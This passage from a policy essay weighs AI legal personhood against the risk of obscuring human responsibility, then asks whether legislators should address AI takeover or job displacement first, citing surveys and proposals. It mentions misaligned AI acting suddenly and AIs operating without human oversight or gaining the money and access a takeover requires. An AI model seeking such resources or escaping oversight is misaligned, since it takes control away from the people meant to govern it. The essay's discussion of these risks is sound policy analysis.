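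Pope Leo XIV raised another objection in October 2026, telling AI scientists that giving AI rights or legal personhood risks obscuring human responsibility (Catholic World News, *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI's development*, 2026). For example, a company whose software injured someone could tell the victim to sue the software. Salib and Goldstein answer that laws designed to hold people accountable will fail once AIs operate without human oversight. The Pope's objection is stronger while people still choose what AI does. Legislators could partly address it by keeping developers liable even if an AI had its own assets, though developers might then have little reason to let their AI keep any.

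### Which danger to work on first

Kulveit and colleagues observe that most work on existential risk from AI has been about deliberate misuse and sudden action by misaligned systems. They want more work on how people could keep their influence when AI does what it is told. Davidson doubts that gradual disempowerment is a distinct risk, which suggests putting more effort into misalignment and the concentration of power instead.

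*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, 2025) reports survey experiments with 10,800 participants in which headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but did not reduce their concern about immediate harms. This is evidence against the claim, often made by critics of AI companies, that talk of catastrophe distracts the public from harm that AI is already doing. The evidence is about newspaper readers, though, and legislators have more reason to choose between the two concerns because they have time to pass only a few laws.

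Some proposals cover both dangers. In June, Anthropic proposed mandatory testing along with capital accounts, wage insurance and a larger safety net, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). But none of the five principles in Amodei's November outline deals with jobs or ownership.

The best reason to address takeover first is that people might never be able to reverse it, whereas voters who lose their jobs can still elect a government that helps them. But voters may lose that power once the state no longer needs their work and cooperation. Waiting to address displacement would also let companies and governments give AI more of the money and access that a takeover requires. Both problems therefore have deadlines, and nobody knows which comes first. Slower development would postpone both, so people have a reason to support it whichever problem they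 would address first.
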